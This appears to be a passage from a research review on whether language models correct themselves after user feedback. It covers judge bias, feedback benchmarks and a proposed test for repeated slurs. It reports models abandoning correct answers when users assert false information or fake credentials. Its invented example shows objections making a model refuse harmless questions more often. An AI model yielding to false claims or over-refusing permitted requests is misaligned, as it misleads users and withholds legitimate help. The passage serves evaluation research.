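Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the better of the two revisions. On real data, it chose Gemini 3 Flash's revision without feedback 55.4% of the time and the one with feedback 32.5% of the time. For Qwen, the figures were 51.8% and 35.0%, and the rest were ties.

Some of these choices may be correct, because both revisions can fix the fault and the one without feedback can be better in other ways. The researchers therefore limited the comparison to cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the fault. On real data, the judge chose that revision in 34% of these cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. On planted errors, the rates were higher, at 54.6% and 80.8%.

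One likely reason is that revisions made without feedback more often changed the style than the content, and the judge seems to favour polish. Judges also tend to miss errors that they couldn't have fixed alone. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the corrected one in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error without feedback, but in 72.2% where it had needed feedback.

The judge's instructions also left out the complaint, so on real data it may have had no information about what the user was missing. Liu and colleagues found that on LMSYS-Chat-1M, answers written using the complaint beat answers written from scratch in 48% of comparisons when the scorer had the complaint, but in only 19% when it didn't. Giving the scorer the complaint removed much of the apparent harm from using feedback, but a 48% win rate still isn't evidence of a benefit.

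The results on real complaints are less certain than those on planted errors because they depend on weaker labels. People reviewed samples of both kinds to check the labels, which record whether a revision fixed the fault. Agreement, apparently between these people and the judge, had a kappa of 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on 63 revisions from real conversations. If the people and the judge had each labelled 60% of those revisions as fixed, a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on about 64% of them, compared with 52% by chance.

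If the judge made mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of revision, the measured gain on real data would be too small, so labelling errors alone don't explain it. But this judge read the complaint, so it might accept a revision that repeats the user's words without solving the problem, which would exaggerate the gain.

The weak labels also undermine the 34% and 54% figures, because the same labels were used to select the cases. The judge chose Gemini's revision with feedback in 34.0% of the selected cases, barely more than the 32.5% in all real cases. Either the judge couldn't recognise the corrections, or many of the selected cases were mislabelled. The planted errors are therefore better evidence that judges overlook real corrections, but how often this happens in ordinary conversations remains unknown.

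The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A complaint can help a model fix the answer it refers to, even though Liu and colleagues found on WildBench that training on thousands of such fixes makes a model worse at other requests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training too, but they didn't train any models on the feedback.

### When correct feedback isn't enough

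Even accurate feedback often fails to correct a model. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama and Claude 3.7 models up to ten attempts at questions in maths, science and general knowledge. After each wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing the solution. Scores usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On competition maths, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below the score they could have reached by using all the feedback.

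The researchers had another model sort Claude's remaining errors by cause. Depending on the test, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. People agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. The cause of this failure is unknown. Neither model confidence nor familiarity with the subject explained which errors persisted.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a more optimistic result with a different kind of feedback. It gave 34 models up to five turns to improve their answers to 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. When the feedback listed the unmet requirements, Claude Opus 4.1 rose by 79.7 points to 98.4%, and most open-weight models with at least 70 billion parameters passed 90%, but Llama 3.1 8B gained only 28.7 points. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points.

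The contrast probably comes from how much the feedback reveals. In RefineBench, the same checklist supplies the feedback and the score, so the model learns what will be scored. In *Feedback Friction*, the model still has to work out the answer. An objection to a slur is closer to RefineBench's feedback, because the user can name the word to remove. Even this was once hard for models. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), only models with 175 billion parameters had any real success at removing named offensive words from a sentence.

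Keeping the bad text in the conversation may also make a model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on commands to other software. When a failed command and its error message stayed in the prompt, the probability of choosing that command again from four options rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect came from the text of the command, and adding "do not repeat" didn't help. Replacing the command with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. A user who quotes a slur while objecting to it might similarly make the model more likely to repeat it, but a result about software commands in very small models may not carry over to slurs in larger ones.

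A good test must also include feedback that the model should reject. Jiang and colleagues asked for another attempt only after a wrong answer, so their test couldn't show whether feedback would make a model abandon a correct one. *FB-Bench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers feedback on both wrong and correct answers, with 591 examples in Chinese. Models often abandoned good answers when the feedback contained false information or invented credentials. A toxicity test could include a user who claims to be a linguist and insists that a slur is the polite term.

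### Conversations that continue after the objection

*SaFeRDialogues* (Ung, Xu and Boureau, 2021) is the closest dataset to the case of a user objecting to a slur. It starts from conversations that end in an unsafe message. Paid workers wrote an objection to each unsafe message, and others wrote a considerate reply, which produced 7,881 dialogues. Training one chatbot on these dialogues raised the share of its replies to objections that included an apology from 19.2% to about 90%, and the share that a safety classifier rated safe from 76% to 100%.

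An apology doesn't show that the model will stop doing what the user objected to. Ung and colleagues measured the chatbot's reply to the objection, not what it said several turns later, and they didn't aim to make it safer in general. They also found that, as a side effect, a variant trained on differently formatted data said "sorry" in 25% of ordinary replies, and only 40% of those apologies were appropriate.

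*Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) reports that models remove toxicity much less successfully from dialogues than from single messages, partly because the toxicity builds up over several turns. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests later turns with real WildChat conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one wasn't. Using real messages makes the test more realistic, but the users were responding to ChatGPT, so their messages may not fit another model's answers. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias, avoids this problem by having a language model play the user and adapt each question to the last answer, but a simulated user may not behave like a person.

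Chat logs contain real objections and the answers that followed. Liu and colleagues compared answers before and after a complaint, using a scorer that was given the complaint. The later answer was rated better 58% of the time in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 74% of the time in WildChat. These comparisons have no control, because the logs don't show what the model would have written if the user had merely asked it to try again. A stronger test would recruit people to talk to a model, save the conversation when someone objects, and continue it both with and without the objection.

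### Later conversations and unrelated answers

A paired test of training needs two copies of the model, one trained with the feedback and one trained on the same conversations without it. The tester gives both copies new prompts that don't mention the feedback. Jin and colleagues found that some lessons carry over. They simulated users who pointed out which step of a maths solution was wrong, and training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. They compared the trained model with the model before training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

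A model can also apply feedback to requests it wasn't meant for. *RLVF* (2024) measured how well trained models followed a piece of feedback where it applied and how much their answers changed where it didn't. With existing training methods, the models that followed the feedback best also applied it most to unrelated requests. The paper's method, C3PO, greatly reduced this problem and made the models only slightly worse at following the feedback. A toxicity test should include requests that resemble the original one but to which the feedback doesn't apply, such as a question about the history of a slur.

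### An illustration with a slur

In an invented example, a tester takes 500 conversations in which an assistant has used a slur about a user's neighbours and continues each one in two versions. In one, the user objects to the slur and asks for a new answer, while in the other the user only asks for a new answer. Both versions then include the same ten requests and then the same harmless questions about the neighbours' community, including one about a news report on racist abuse.

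| Measure | No objection | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| New answer contains the slur | 30% | 2% |
| Slur returns at least once in the ten later turns | 40% | 26% |
| Model refuses a harmless question | 4% | 15% |

The slur came back later in 26% of these conversations, so a tester who stopped after the new answer would have judged the correction almost complete when it wasn't. This figure rises with the number of turns, just as toxicity probability rises with the number of continuations. The objection also made the model refuse harmless questions almost four times as often. If the model also refused some of the ten later requests, part of the fall in repeats came from answering less, so the tester should also report repeats as a share of answered requests.

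People should check a sample of the repeats, since quoting the word to explain why it is offensive is different from using it. They should also look for substitutes, because a model can drop one slur and use another. For the main count, checking directly for the fault is safer than having a judge pick the better conversation, because the judge often picked uncorrected answers.

Open weights allow a more sensitive measurement. Adapting Gumaan's method, a tester can calculate the probability of the slur at the same point in both versions of a conversation:

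G = log π(slur | no objection) − log π(slur | objection).

If the objection lowers the probability from 2% to 0.5%, G is log 4, or about 1.4. If it raises the probability to 4%, G is about −0.7. G can reveal a change even if neither version produces the slur, but it covers only the exact word the tester chose.

No shared benchmark appears to measure both how often a model repeats toxic output after an objection and how often it refuses harmless requests. SaFeRDialogues covers only the immediate reply, and FB-Bench has no toxicity task. According to Lee and colleagues, the earlier benchmark CriticEval includes tasks on harmlessness but doesn't test conversations of several turns. A new benchmark could start with the public objections in SaFeRDialogues and add later turns, a version without the objection, and harmless questions like those in XSTest.
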